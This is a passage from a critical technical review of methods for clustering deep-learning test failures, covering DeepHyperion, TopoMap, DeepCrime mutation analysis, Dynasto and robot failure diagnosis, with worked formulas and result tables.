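| Handwritten digits | 72%, 67%, 61% | 67% | 21% |
| Steering | 75%, 99%, 88% | 87% | 19% |
| Android apps | 71%, 86%, 85% | 81% | 32% |
| Film reviews | 83%, 56%, 98% | 79% | 16% |

The difference was at least 46 points for every kind of data, even though the pipelines, features and models differed from those of the earlier study, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that each cluster represents a unique fault. That conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports, because they examined only twelve clusters and omitted the same controls as the earlier study.

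The paper also doesn't mention repeating the test with new random choices or say whether the original training data was kept, and both details affect how to read the results. The training data matters because, elsewhere in the same study, adding the original data helped the steering networks and hurt the malware detectors.

The small number of held-out apps is another concern. One of the two detectors made about 166 errors, which formed at least 14 clusters, so an average cluster had fewer than 12 apps, with fewer than two held out. A result such as 71 percent requires at least seven held-out apps in a single run, so the researchers must have used larger clusters or averaged several runs. Either way, a few apps could change the result considerably.

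For steering, a very small improvement may count as a repair. With an error threshold of 10 degrees, for example, reducing an error from 10.1 to 9.9 degrees would count. Zhang and colleagues don't specify the threshold for this test, though elsewhere in the study they use eleven thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees.

The film review results show most clearly why the control for class confusion is necessary. If the largest clusters mainly separate the model's two possible errors, then retraining on negative reviews misclassified as positive would make the model answer "negative" more often, which would repair the rest of that cluster and almost nothing outside it. Repair rates of 98 percent inside a cluster and 13 percent outside would follow even if the failures in the cluster shared no more specific fault.

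*GIST* (2023), a study of whether generated test inputs can be transferred between models, includes a similar experiment with less consistent results. On images, retraining on one cluster repaired between 33 and 100 percent of the failures in that cluster and between about 6 and 12 percent of those in other clusters. On text, it repaired up to 55 percent of the failures in other clusters, which is hard to reconcile with the clusters having separate faults, unless retraining alone repairs about as many. Because the rates in other clusters range from 6 to 55 percent across these studies, a researcher can't take a baseline from earlier work and has to measure it each time.

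### Creating failures with a known cause

In their study of 99 pipelines, Attaoui and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown causes by making correct images fail. They used six systems, which detect gaze direction, closed eyes, head position, occupied car seats, steering angles and the positions of other cars. They took test images that a system had handled correctly and altered them in one of nine ways:

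- a hand across the face, a face mask, sunglasses or ordinary glasses
- noise, blur or darkness
- a smaller picture inside a black border, as if someone had set up the camera wrongly
- an object that the system had never seen in training, such as a washing machine on the back seat

Since the system was right before the alteration and wrong after it, the alteration must have caused the failure. Only some alterations make sense for each system, so there were four to eight causes per system and 29 altogether, with 20 to 90 images per cause. The researchers also mixed in some of each system's natural failures, because a real collection would contain them.

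The 99 pipelines are all the combinations of 11 sources of features, three options for dimensionality reduction (PCA, UMAP or none) and three clustering algorithms (K-means, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN). Four of the sources are networks trained on ImageNet. Four more are the same networks after fine-tuning, or further training, on images from the system's test set. The others are an autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild images, and two kinds of heatmap of the model under test, including HUDD's.

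### Purity and coverage

Attaoui and colleagues scored each pipeline by purity and coverage. The purity of a cluster C is the share of its images that have its most common cause:

P(C) = max over f of |C_f| / |C|

Here |C| is the number of images in the cluster and |C_f| is the number of those with cause f. A cluster of eight blurred images and two dark ones has a purity of 0.8. The researchers averaged purity over all clusters that contained at least one altered image.

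Coverage is the share of causes that an engineer would probably notice. A cause counts as covered if at least 90 percent of the images in at least one cluster have that cause. The cluster in the example covers neither blur nor darkness.

Neither purity nor coverage penalises a pipeline for splitting one cause across several clusters. If every failure had its own cluster, both would be perfect, although the clustering would be useless. They also don't penalise a pipeline for discarding failures as noise. If it put two of 90 blurred images in a cluster and discarded the other 88, it would still cover blur with a pure cluster.

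The best pipelines all used an ImageNet network without fine-tuning, followed by UMAP and DBSCAN. The percentages are averages over the six systems.

| Features | Purity | Coverage | Causes covered | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 94.3% | 96.7% | 28 of 29 | 174 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.9% | 93.3% | 27 of 29 | 179 |
| Inception-V3 | 90.7% | 100% | 29 of 29 | 161 |

Attaoui and colleagues recommend the VGG-16 version, mainly because it works best for uncommon causes. Its weakest results were on car seats, where purity was 80 percent and it missed one of the five causes.

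These results are good evidence that a black-box pipeline can produce clusters in which nearly all the images share a visible problem. They also show that access to the model's internals isn't always an advantage. Pipelines with unmodified ImageNet networks had a median purity of 80 percent, against 65 percent for those that used heatmaps or an autoencoder. Attaoui and colleagues explain that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the prediction, while blur or darkness affects the whole image. Two blurred faces can therefore have different heatmaps if the model relied on the mouth in one and the eyes in the other.

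### Rare causes

In the first experiments, every cause of failure within a system had the same number of images. The researchers then made ten new collections for each system, randomly varying the number of images per cause. They called a cause infrequent if it accounted for less than 18 percent of the failures in its collection, the median share.

For the recommended pipeline, purity fell from 100 percent for frequent causes to 94 percent for infrequent ones, and coverage fell from 100 to 85 percent. The drop was largest with K-means, which covered only 34 percent of the infrequent causes when used with ResNet-50 features and UMAP. DBSCAN does better because it can form a small cluster wherever the points are dense enough, while K-means tends to form clusters of similar size and scatters the rare images among them.

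The recommended pipeline still covered more than 90 percent of causes that each accounted for 5 to 20 percent of the failures. Below 5 percent, no pipeline did well. This seriously limits its use for counting faults, since the average cluster of the 12-layer network contains only about 0.5 percent of the network's failures. The comparison is imperfect because DBSCAN requires a minimum number of nearby points, not a minimum share of the failures, so fifteen similar images among thousands may be easier to find than three among a hundred. Still, most clusters that researchers count as faults are so small that the experiments with known causes provide little support for them.

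### Whether natural causes are harder to separate

Blur and darkness are probably easier to recognise than most natural causes of failure, because each changes the whole image and the researchers applied each one alone, at a fixed strength. For darkness, they reduced the brightness to 30 percent of the original. A network trained on photographs is likely to represent such a change clearly, regardless of how the model under test responds to it.

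Attaoui and colleagues checked this with natural failures of the gaze, closed-eye and head-position systems. A simulator had generated the images, so the researchers could identify likely causes from its settings, such as a gaze angle close to the border between two labels or an eye that is barely open. These causes are less certain than the artificial ones, because a shadow might have caused the failure on an image with a borderline angle.

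The recommended pipeline's purity fell to 87 percent on these three systems, from either 100 percent or about 97 percent with artificial causes, depending on which of the study's tables is used. HUDD's heatmaps combined with UMAP and DBSCAN had the highest purity on natural failures, at 92 percent. The artificial causes were therefore easier for the recommended pipeline, and they probably favoured features from outside networks over information from the model itself.

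The purity of 87 percent is also less impressive than it would be if the causes were equally common. Of the 283 natural failures of the closed-eye detector, 279 had the same presumed cause, an unrealistic position of the pupil, so almost any grouping of them would have a purity close to 99 percent. Putting all the failures of each system into a single cluster would give a purity of 99 percent for closed eyes, 50 percent for head position and 16 percent for gaze, an average of 55 percent. The pipeline did much better than this baseline.

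Some images also had more than one presumed cause. For example, an image of an eye that was barely open and looking in a borderline direction would count towards the purity of a cluster for either cause. This makes high purity easier to achieve, so the real difference between artificial and natural causes may be larger than the difference in their scores.

The recommended pipeline covered all the natural causes, but under a more lenient rule. A cluster counted as covering its most common cause, even if that cause accounted for less than 90 percent of its images. The result is therefore not comparable with the 96.7 percent for artificial causes.

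### Several clusters for one cause

The clearest evidence against counting each cluster as a fault is that the recommended pipeline produced 174 clusters for the 28 artificial causes it covered, or about six per cause. For head position alone, it produced 77 clusters for eight causes.

Attaoui and colleagues treat the extra clusters as a minor problem. An engineer who sees six clusters of blurred faces will soon realise that they share a cause, and looking through 174 clusters is still much less work than looking through every image. But for someone who uses the number of clusters to estimate the number of faults, the extra clusters are errors. They also contradict the claim that the number of clusters is a minimum for the number of faults. The exact ratio of clusters to causes won't carry over to other studies, because it depends on the settings and the algorithm. For example, ResNet-50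 features with HDBSCAN and no dimensionality reduction produced almost 12 clusters per cause.

The extra clusters may reflect real differences. The network may fail on blurred faces turned left for a different reason than on blurred faces turned right. The experiment can't rule this out, because it controls only what is wrong with the image. Mutation analysis is a more direct test because it introduces the defect into the model.

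The retraining test, as researchers have reported it so far, would probably not detect this much splitting. Suppose each of the eight head-position causes accounts for about ten of the 77 clusters, and a researcher retrains on one cluster. Nine of the other 76 clusters share its cause. If retraining repairs 67 percent of the failures in those nine and 28 percent in the remaining 67, the average for the other clusters is about 33 percent. That is half the rate in the cluster used for retraining, so the researcher would conclude that the clusters represent different faults.

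## Dividing the whole input space into regions

Some researchers divide all the inputs into regions first and then look at where the failures fall. Clustering only the failures leaves out the similar inputs that the system handled correctly, so a tester can't see how often the system fails on that kind of input. Suppose a digit classifier misreads 30 crossed sevens. If the test set contains 40 crossed sevens, the crossbar is clearly a problem. If it contains 3,000, the classifier reads 99 percent of them correctly, and the 30 errors probably have some other cause.

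Regions formed this way don't depend on which inputs a particular model gets wrong, so a tester can keep the same regions after the developer retrains the model and check whether failures have disappeared from one region and appeared in another.

### A grid of hand-defined features

Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021), in *DeepHyperion*, defined their regions by features that people can name. Three of the researchers looked at 30 MNIST digits, agreed on some features, and then rated 600 more digits on five-point scales. Next they looked for simple measurements that matched the ratings. They measured boldness by the number of light pixels (correlation with the ratings 0.67), discontinuity by the total length of the gaps between strokes (0.90), and rotation by the slope of a line fitted through the digit (0.43). They dropped a fourth feature, smoothness, because the raters often disagreed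 about it and no measurement matched it.

Any two of these features make a grid. With rotation and boldness, for example, one cell holds thin upright digits and another holds bold digits that lean left. DeepHyperion, the tool, fills the grid with generated digits:

1. Convert some real digits into curves, as DeepJanus does, and put each in its cell.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and slightly change the digit in it.
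3. Measure the new digit's features, which determine its cell, and how close the model comes to misreading it.
4. Keep the new digit if its cell is empty or if it is closer to failure than the digit already there.

Each cell keeps the worst input found for it. A new digit can replace only the one in its own cell, so a bold digit that fails badly can't displace a thin one, and near-copies can't fill the collection. In one-hour runs that started from 900 fives, DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 cells for every pair of features. DeepJanus reached fewer cells in the same time, although it was not designed to fill this grid.

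DeepHyperion also reports, for each cell, the share of generated inputs that made the model fail. For example, thin fives that lean left nearly always caused a failure, and a developer can act on a description like that. But most of these inputs are slightly altered versions of digits that the search had kept because they were close to failure, so the model may fail on ordinary thin, left-leaning fives much less often than the map suggests. Some labels are also doubtful, because many of the failing bold fives have a stroke that closes into a loop, which makes them look like a 6 or a 9.

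The choice of features largely determines what a tester can learn. Zohdinasab and colleagues also tested a simulated car that had to stay in its lane. When they described each road by its number of turns and its sharpest bend, no cell had a high probability of failure. When they replaced the number of turns with the car's average distance from the middle of the lane, a clear region of failures appeared. But a car that drives far from the middle is already close to leaving the lane, so this feature mostly describes the failure rather than explaining why it happens.

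Defining features by hand also takes experts, who have to start again for every new kind of input. In *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, Zohdinasab (2024) presents a successor, DeepTheia, that removes this step. It takes its features from a neural network already trained on that type of image, and alters the images with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator.

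### How TopoMap forms its regions

TopoMap, the tool De Vita and colleagues describe in their revised paper of October 2026, divides an existing dataset, including training and test inputs, into regions. It needs neither hand-defined features nor a generator. It first reduces each input to an embedding, for example from 784 pixels to 86 numbers for an MNIST digit. Then it clusters the embeddings, and each cluster becomes a region of the map.

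Some clustering algorithms, such as K-means, need the number of clusters in advance. TopoMap starts with the number of classes, which is ten for MNIST. It labels each cluster with the most common class among its training inputs, so a cluster with 60 sevens and 5 ones is labeled "7". It treats this label as the prediction for every test input in the cluster and measures the accuracy. It repeats this with 20 clusters, then 30, and so on, until adding clusters barely raises the accuracy.

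TopoMap stops adding clusters when the gain in accuracy per added cluster, averaged over the last two steps, falls below 0.001. Suppose the accuracy is 0.850 with 70 clusters, 0.862 with 80 and 0.868 with 90. The gains per cluster are 0.0012 and 0.0006, which average 0.0009, so TopoMap stops at 90. Each step adds as many clusters as there are classes, so TopoMap can stop at a larger gain per step when the data has more classes. For news articles on 46 topics, it can stop while each step still adds more than four percentage points of accuracy.

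A bigger weakness is that the rule ignores differences that don't help predict the class. For example, if crossed and plain sevens already lie in clusters labelled "7", separating them doesn't improve the accuracy, even though the crossbar may be what makes the model fail.

TopoMap repeats the process with several embeddings and clustering algorithms, and then has to choose among the resulting maps. De Vita and colleagues reason that a person would judge a map by whether the regions look different from one another, and they use a neural network in that person's place. The network learns to predict the region of each training input from the original data, such as the pixels. The researchers then test it on every pair of regions:

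accuracy(A, B) = ½ × (share of A's inputs recognised as A + share of B's inputs recognised as B)

This is a simpler but equivalent form of their formula. It leaves out inputs that the network assigns to a third region. Their example has ten inputs in three regions, which the network sorts as follows:

| True region | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
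| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network never confuses A with B, so that pair scores 1. For A and C, it correctly classifies two of four inputs and one of two, so the average is 1/2. For B and C, it correctly classifies two of three and one of two, which gives (2/3 + 1/2) / 2 = 7/12. The map's score is the lowest of the three, 1/2, the same as guessing would achieve. TopoMap keeps the map with the highest score.

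De Vita and colleagues applied this to six datasets, and the table shows the map that TopoMap selected for each. SVD is closely related to PCA, and t-SNE keeps neighbours together much as UMAP does. LDA finds directions that separate the labelled classes, and BIRCH is a hierarchical clustering method for large datasets.

| Data | Method | Regions | Hardest pair | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
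| MNIST digits | SVD, K-means | 90 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | PCA, K-means | 40 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Voices of five politicians | t-SNE, K-means | 40 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| News articles | PCA, BIRCH | 138 | 0.68 | −0.09 |
| Road images | t-SNE, BIRCH | 9 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Simulated eyes | LDA, K-means | 27 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

The usual cluster scores conflict with this choice. The voices have one of the two highest silhouette scores, but the network does worse than guessing on their hardest pair. The digits have a silhouette score near zero, yet the network distinguishes even their hardest pair 94 percent of the time. De Vita and colleagues found no consistent agreement with two other common scores either. Part of the conflict may come from t-SNE, which produced both of the high silhouette scores and can inflate them as UMAP does.

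The low scores for digits and photographs also mean that neighbouring regions touch. A network can learn the border between two such regions even if it runs through evenly spread inputs, so a score of 0.94 doesn't show that the border separates two natural groups. The criterion also tends to favour maps with few regions. Nine regions make 36 pairs and 90 regions make 4,005, and the more pairs there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be hard to tell apart.

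### Whether people see the same regions

To test whether the network is a reasonable substitute for a person, De Vita and colleagues chose 30 pairs of regions from MNIST and 30 from CIFAR-10, some easy for the network and some hard. For each pair, participants recruited online saw 15 example images from each region and then sorted new images into the two regions. The researchers collected 20 valid responses for every pair.

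On MNIST, the participants' accuracy had a correlation of 0.735 with the network's. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.351, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). The participants' ratings of difficulty were also clearly related to the network's accuracy on MNIST, but almost unrelated to it on CIFAR-10.

The MNIST result is good evidence that people and the network find the same pairs hard. It is weaker evidence that the regions capture details within a digit, because 73 percent of the participants said they relied on which digit they saw, and recognizing the digit is enough to tell a region of twos from a region of sevens.

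On CIFAR-10, 83 percent looked at the subject of the picture, but the regions often don't follow the subject. Three regions that contain horses differ mainly in the background, which is dark in one, white in another and bright outdoor scenery in the third. De Vita and colleagues expected this, because PCA works on the pixels and mostly captures overall appearance. A tester who wants regions based on content would need different features, such as those from VGG-16.

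### Mutation analysis with DeepCrime

A map of the inputs is useful for testing only if faults show up more in some regions than in others. De Vita and colleagues checked whether they do through mutation analysis, using DeepCrime's deliberately defective models.

Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) designed the tool DeepCrime by reviewing the records of three earlier studies of real faults. They set aside faults that crash the program, since any test would reveal those, and turned the rest into 35 kinds of change, of which the tool implements 24. Most have adjustable settings, such as the percentage of training data to delete.

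The difference in accuracy between the 20 mutants and the 20 originals counts as a kill only if it is significant (p < 0.05) and at least half as large as the typical spread between trainings. For example, if the originals average 99.2 percent, the mutants average 99.1, and accuracy typically varies by 0.1 points from one training to the next, the difference equals one full spread, which is large enough.

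Researchers normally use mutants to grade a test set. Suppose the training data can expose deletions of 5 to 99 percent of the data, while the test set exposes only deletions of 25 to 99 percent. The test set then covers 74 of the 94 percentage points, for a score of 0.79.

De Vita and colleagues instead used mutants to locate the revealing inputs. They call an input a contributor if the 20 mutants get it wrong more often than the 20 originals do. For each mutant, they ranked the regions by their share of contributors and added regions one at a time to a set until the set killed the mutant. They then checked how often random sets of the same size killed it.

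| Data | Test inputs in the killing set | Contributors in the killing set | Contributors in random sets | Random sets that kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2.5% | 25% | 9% | 42% |
| Photographs | 5% | 57% | 48% | 74% |
| Voices | 4% | 57% | 23% | 49% |
| News articles | 10% | 68% | 24% | 41% |
| Road images | 30% | 22% | 17% | 88% |
| Simulated eyes | 4% | 81% | 68% | 99% |
| **Average** | **9%** | **52%** | **31%** | **65%** |

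These results are for mutants that the whole test set can kill. On average, about 9 percent of the test inputs were enough to kill them, and random sets of the same size did so 65 percent of the time. Without the road images, the average would be 5 percent instead of 9. For the simulated eyes, the map makes almost no difference, because nearly any set of that size kills the mutants.

TopoMap's sets have a reported killing probability of 100 percent because De Vita and colleagues chose the regions knowing which inputs each mutant got wrong, and kept adding regions until the mutant was killed. A tester with a new model doesn't have this information, so the 35-point advantage over random sets isn't an estimate of how well the map would work in practice.

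### How much the regions add

Even meaningless regions would do well in this experiment. In the MNIST mutants with noisy training data, 1.4 percent of the 10,000 test images are contributors. Splitting the images at random into 90 groups of about 111 would put one or two contributors in an average group, but probably five or six, or about 5 percent, in the group with the most. TopoMap's killing sets for these mutants contain 7 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for random sets. The regions do seem to concentrate the contributors, but much of their advantage over random sets could come from picking the best regions afterwards.

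The regions do far better on some other defects. When DeepCrime makes two classes overlap, by copying images of one digit and labelling them as another, 12 percent of the test images are contributors, but they make up 97 percent of TopoMap's killing set. That is much too high to result from grouping the images at random. But a single digit also accounts for roughly 12 percent of the test images, so sorting them by digit might have worked as well. De Vita and colleagues don't compare the map with a division by class.

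The results for mutants that the full test set cannot kill are harder to trust. On MNIST, TopoMap's sets killed 93 percent of them, while random sets of the same size killed 4 percent. But even if a mutant behaved exactly like the original, some regions would look worse by chance, and a procedure that picks those regions and then tests them on the same predictions could easily find a "significant" difference.

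The CIFAR-10 data suggest that chance plays a large part in which images count as contributors. For mutants that the full test set couldn't kill, between 34 and 38 percent of all test images still counted. An image needs only one extra error in 20 trainings to qualify, and many images must vary that much from one training to the next anyway. Humbatova and colleagues were more careful in the original DeepCrime study, treating two such probabilities as different only if their confidence intervals didn't overlap.

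De Vita and colleagues could measure the problem by training the unaltered program another 20 times and treating the results as a mutant. If TopoMap's procedure "killed" this copy as often as it killed the stubborn mutants, the 93 percent would not be evidence that it detects mutations. Choosing the regions with half of the trained models and testing those regions on the other half would also remove most of the advantage of hindsight.

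### Comparisons with DeepHyperion and DeepGini

De Vita and colleagues could compare TopoMap with DeepHyperion only on MNIST. They sorted the existing test images into DeepHyperion's grid one digit at a time and split TopoMap's regions by digit, so that both maps had a little under 40 groups per digit. The two maps divided the digits quite differently, with a similarity of 0.605 on a scale where 1 means identical groups. In the sets that killed the mutants, 96 percent of TopoMap's images were contributors, against 88 percent of DeepHyperion's.

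The eight-point difference means little because the sets are tiny. On average, TopoMap's sets contain about three images (0.027 percent of the test images) and DeepHyperion's contain four or five (0.045 percent). Splitting regions by digit leaves hundreds of fragments, such as two images of ones in a region full of sevens. With so many to choose from, either method can find a few images that a given mutant often gets wrong.

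A second comparison measured how well each map separates the images that a classifier misreads from the rest. TopoMap did better on three of the digit classifiers and DeepHyperion on three others. TopoMap's main advantage is that it doesn't require anyone to define features such as boldness or rotation first.

On MNIST, DeepGini's selections contained nearly twice as many contributors as TopoMap's, which De Vita and colleagues consider a fairly small gap. The gap is probably larger in real use, because TopoMap's regions were chosen with knowledge of the mutants' errors and DeepGini's selections were not. DeepGini's sets killed 70 percent of the killable mutants, which is a genuine test result, unlike TopoMap's 100 percent.

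### One region, many faults

De Vita and colleagues also counted how often the same region appears in the killing sets of different mutants. On MNIST, one region appears in 67.7 percent of the sets, and the next most common in 35 percent. A killing set contains only about two of the 90 regions, so if the regions were equally likely to be chosen, each would appear in 2 or 3 percent of the sets. On the other datasets, the most common region appears in 27 to 65 percent of the sets. The 65 percent, for the road images, is less surprising because there are only nine regions and a killing set contains almost a third of the images.

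The 62 killable MNIST mutants have very different defects, including wrong labels, missing data, an unsuitable loss function and a low learning rate. Many of them cause failures in the same region of the input space, so a tester who finds a group of failures there can't infer which defect the model has, or how many. This is a serious problem for counting clusters as faults if a fault means a developer's mistake. It is less of a problem if a fault means a weakness of the trained model, since the region may well be a single weakness that many different mistakes expose.

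The result doesn't apply directly to the failure clusters of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, which contain only failures and are often much smaller. Different defects might cause different failures within the same large region, and smaller clusters could separate those failures.

The same kind of defect can also show up in different regions. De Vita and colleagues took the regions that killed one mutant and tried them on mutants with the same kind of defect at other settings. The regions usually killed at least half of these mutants, but they killed all of them only about a third of the time, averaged over the 17 kinds of defect. For deleted training data, they killed all of them only 3 percent of the time, so deleting a little data evidently doesn't harm exactly the same inputs as deleting a lot.

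Some of the recurrence may be an artefact. Images for which the original network's output changes between training runs will often count as contributors by chance, whatever the defect, so a region full of them will rank high for many mutants. The researchers also seem to have compared every mutant with the same 20 originals. If those happened to do unusually well in one region, every mutant would look worse there. Two-thirds of all killing sets is a lot to explain this way, but the harmless copies would help here too, by showing how often the same region comes up when there is no defect.

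### How realistic the injected faults are

All of these results come from injected faults, so they matter to testers only as far as real faults behave in the same way. Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, measured this with 62 real faults that have a known fix. They applied DeepCrime to each fixed program and trained every version five times. For each test input, they recorded how often the mutant got it wrong when the fixed model got it right, and did the same for the real fault. The realism of a mutant is the overlap between the two patterns:

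realism = Σ min(m, f) / Σ max(m, f)

Here m and f are the probabilities that an input exposes the mutant and the real fault, and the sums run over all test inputs. Suppose there are three inputs, which expose the mutant with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the real fault with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. The smaller probabilities for each input add up to 0.6 and the larger ones to 1.6, so the realism is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. It would be 1 if the two probabilities were equal for every input.

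For most kinds of defect, the median realism was only between about 0.15 and 0.30. A few mutants scored close to 1, but no kind of defect did so reliably. In their earlier study, Ahmed and colleagues also used a looser measure, dividing the same overlap by the mutant's total alone. In the example, this gives 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6. Most of DeepCrime's defects had a median above 0.5 on this measure. Inputs that expose a mutant therefore have a fair chance of exposing the real fault too, but the real fault also causes failures that the mutant doesn't. The match was poorest for faults in the training data, the category that most developers in the survey by Humbatova and colleagues had encountered.

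A realism of 0.2 is hard to judge without knowing the highest score possible in practice. Training varies so much that a real fault would score below 1 even when compared with itself over a second set of training runs. Ahmed and Makedonski don't report that comparison.

They also measured how resistant each mutant is. A mutant is more resistant if fewer inputs expose it and those inputs expose fewer other mutants. Resistance was largely independent of realism, so researchers can't get realistic faults just by choosing ones that are hard to find. Using only the settings that most often scored above the median on both measures cut the number of mutants for 24 further real faults from 4,939 to 2,194. This greatly reduces computation but hardly changed the median realism.

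Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a mutant and a real fault have the same cause. Ahmed and Makedonski point out that the measure compares only which inputs reveal each of them. If many different defects cause failures on the same difficult digits, as the MNIST map suggests, similar inputs could easily reveal two unrelated faults. Some of the real faults in these studies are in models trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so researchers could check directly whether TopoMap's most common regions also expose them.

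## Grouping failures of driving systems and robots in simulation

A driving system or robot makes a long series of decisions before it fails, and each one changes the situation it faces next, whereas a digit classifier fails on a single image. The test input is a scenario, which fixes the road or room, the starting positions and speeds, and sometimes the behaviour of other vehicles. The failure is a collision, a dropped bowl or a broken rule, such as running a red light, and the simulator can usually detect it automatically.

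The error that causes a failure may occur well before it. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) analysed 12 past incidents with Volvo's driverless mining trucks. In one of them, a truck sometimes drove onto a ramp edge that it should have treated as a drop. The software checked for forbidden terrain only below a certain speed, so when the truck briefly exceeded a reduced speed limit, the check switched off and the software missed the edge. The person who reported the incident blamed the speed control. Two crashes can look alike in their last second but begin with different errors, for example when one car fails to detect a braking vehicle and another detects it but brakes too gently.

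### Removing duplicate crashes

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving controllers on a simulated two-lane road with one other vehicle. The tool first trains the other vehicle by trial and error to make the tested car crash. It then replays the successful manoeuvres from different starting positions and speeds to find more crashes.

The other vehicle could force a crash by pulling in directly in front of the car, which no driver could avoid. Like an illegible digit, such a crash reveals nothing about the system under test. Dynasto therefore counts a crash only if the other vehicle kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. With the settings in the study, the safe distance between two vehicles in the same lane is, in metres,

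d = (v_f² − v_l²) / 10 + 0.2 v_f + 5

where v_f is the speed of the following vehicle and v_l that of the leading one, in metres per second. The first term allows for the difference in braking distance, the second for a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, and the last is a fixed margin. If both vehicles drive at 25 metres per second, the safe distance is 10 metres. If the leading one drives at 20, it is 32.5 metres.

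Like the searches for misread digits, this search returns many near-copies. Dynasto describes each crash with 24 numbers, which give the relative positions and speeds of the two vehicles over the last eight steps, and discards a crash if its numbers are too close to those of another. Humeniuk and colleagues labelled about 100 scenarios by hand as similar or distinct and set the threshold for closeness to match those labels. This is a better basis than choosing a threshold that leaves a convenient number of crashes. About 200 different crashes per controller remained.

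### From positions to events

The same 24 numbers are poorly suited to grouping crashes by type. Suppose that in two scenarios another vehicle cuts in ahead of the car and brakes, and the car runs into it. An engineer would file both crashes under "fails to brake after a cut-in". In the first, the gap over the last four steps is 24, 16, 8 and 0 metres. In the second, the car closes in half as fast, and the gap is 12, 8, 4 and 0 metres. The distance between the two lists is √(12² + 8² + 4² + 0²), or about 15, which is large for lists of this size.

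Dynasto therefore translates each run into events before clustering. At every step it records a code, such as 6 when the other vehicle cuts in, 7 when it brakes in the same lane, 0 when nothing notable happens and 999 for the collision. One published example is 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999. Dynasto compares two sequences by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. If two cut-ins follow the same course but one starts a step earlier, its sequence has one fewer 0 and the distance is 1.

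However, replacing the 6 with a 0 also takes one edit, so a run with no cut-in is just as close to the example. Merging repeated codes before the comparison would make the measure less sensitive to timing. Different pairs of events can also get the same code, because Dynasto adds the codes of events that coincide. For example, a vehicle that cuts in while braking (6 + 7) and one that leaves the lane while braking (5 + 8) both get 13.

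To form the clusters, Dynasto links each run to its most similar neighbours, giving each link a strength of 1/(1 + d), where d is the edit distance between the two runs. The Leiden algorithm then looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. It assigns every run to a group, leaving none as noise. Humeniuk and colleagues chose the number of neighbours using about 100 scenarios that they had sorted by hand into seven groups. This makes the clusters more likely to suit an engineer, but their resemblance to an engineer's categories is therefore not independent evidence for them.

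The 200 crashes per controller formed about 12 clusters. After watching the videos, Humeniuk and colleagues described five patterns, such as changing lanes into a vehicle alongside, and placed the dominant ones in two broad categories: unsafe sideways manoeuvres and failure to slow down. A tester could therefore report two, five or about 12 faults. The study gives no reason to prefer any of these counts, because nobody retrained the controllers on one cluster to see which others improved.

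Counting clusters instead of crashes changed the result of one comparison. For the second controller, choosing the starting conditions with a genetic algorithm, which recombines the most successful candidates, produced 31 percent more crashes than choosing them at random, but the difference in the number of clusters was not significant.

### Where a run first goes wrong

Dynasto compares whole sequences of events. Ding, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Zetta ζ*, instead group failed robot runs mainly by their earliest observable divergence, the first moment at which a run departs from successful runs of the same task:

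t = min { t : dist(s_t, s_ref) > ε }

Here s_t is the state of the robot and its surroundings at step t, s_ref is a state from successful runs at the same milestone, such as grasping the object, and ε is a threshold.

Suppose a robot has to put a bowl on a stove, and in two runs the bowl ends up on the floor. In the first run, the gripper closed on the edge of the bowl, which slipped out later. In the second, the grasp was normal but the arm hit a cupboard. The first run diverges at the grasp, and the second while the robot is carrying the bowl. When Zetta clusters failures, it considers the stage at which each run diverges, the first milestone the robot missed, the robot's position relative to the object, and the tool in use. An AI agent then diagnoses the most typical run in each cluster and checks whether the diagnosis fits the others. A later repair has to fix every failure in the cluster.

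The criterion's reliability depends on the collection of successes. If the robot approached the bowl from the left in every recorded success, an approach from the right would count as a divergence even if it was harmless. On one task, putting cream cheese on a bowl, the robot at first succeeded in only 5 percent of runs, which left few successes to compare failures with. Zetta's repairs raised success on the LIBERO-Pro benchmark from 34.5 to 90.8 percent, so the procedure as a whole clearly works, but that figure doesn't show how much the clustering contributed.

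Researchers also disagree about whether the first error in a failed run should count as its cause. *Failing Forward* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest meaningful failure event. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) ignores an early error if the robot recovers from it. If a robot misses an object, grasps it at the second attempt and then fails to place it, the cause is the missed grasp under the first rule and the failed placement under the second. The second rule seems better when the robot recovered completely. But if the second grasp left the object crooked in the gripper, the problem began before the placement. *FailSafe* (2025), which deliberately introduces errors into a robot arm's movements, explicitly allows for tasks that fail several steps after the original error.

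### Varying a failing scenario

A recording can show when a run went wrong, but to find out which details of the scene were necessary for the failure, a tester has to change them and run the scenario again. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 failing scenarios for Autoware, an open-source driving system.

A language model first describes the supposed root cause of each failure: what was involved, how it interacted with the car, what went wrong and which conditions a variant of the scenario has to keep. The model then proposes changes to the weather, the route or other road users, and fixed rules turn each proposal into a scenario the simulator can run. In one case, the car hit a road user in its path, so a useful variant might add rain but has to keep that conflict. When the model received only a summary of the scenario and the label "collision", it produced a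 scenario in which the car ran a red light instead.

After each run, software uses the simulator's alarms and recordings to sort the result into one of four groups: an invalid scenario that doesn't run reliably, no failure, a different failure, or a failure that appears to have the same root cause as the original. Two doctoral students then compared the videos and recordings with the original failure and judged whether its root cause was strictly preserved, partly preserved or not preserved. They counted it as strictly preserved only if the alarm and the recording pointed unambiguously to the same mechanism.

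Cao and colleagues had six language models each make one variant of every scenario, and compared the results with those from the same models given only the summary and label.

| Result | With root-cause description | With label only |
|---|---|---|
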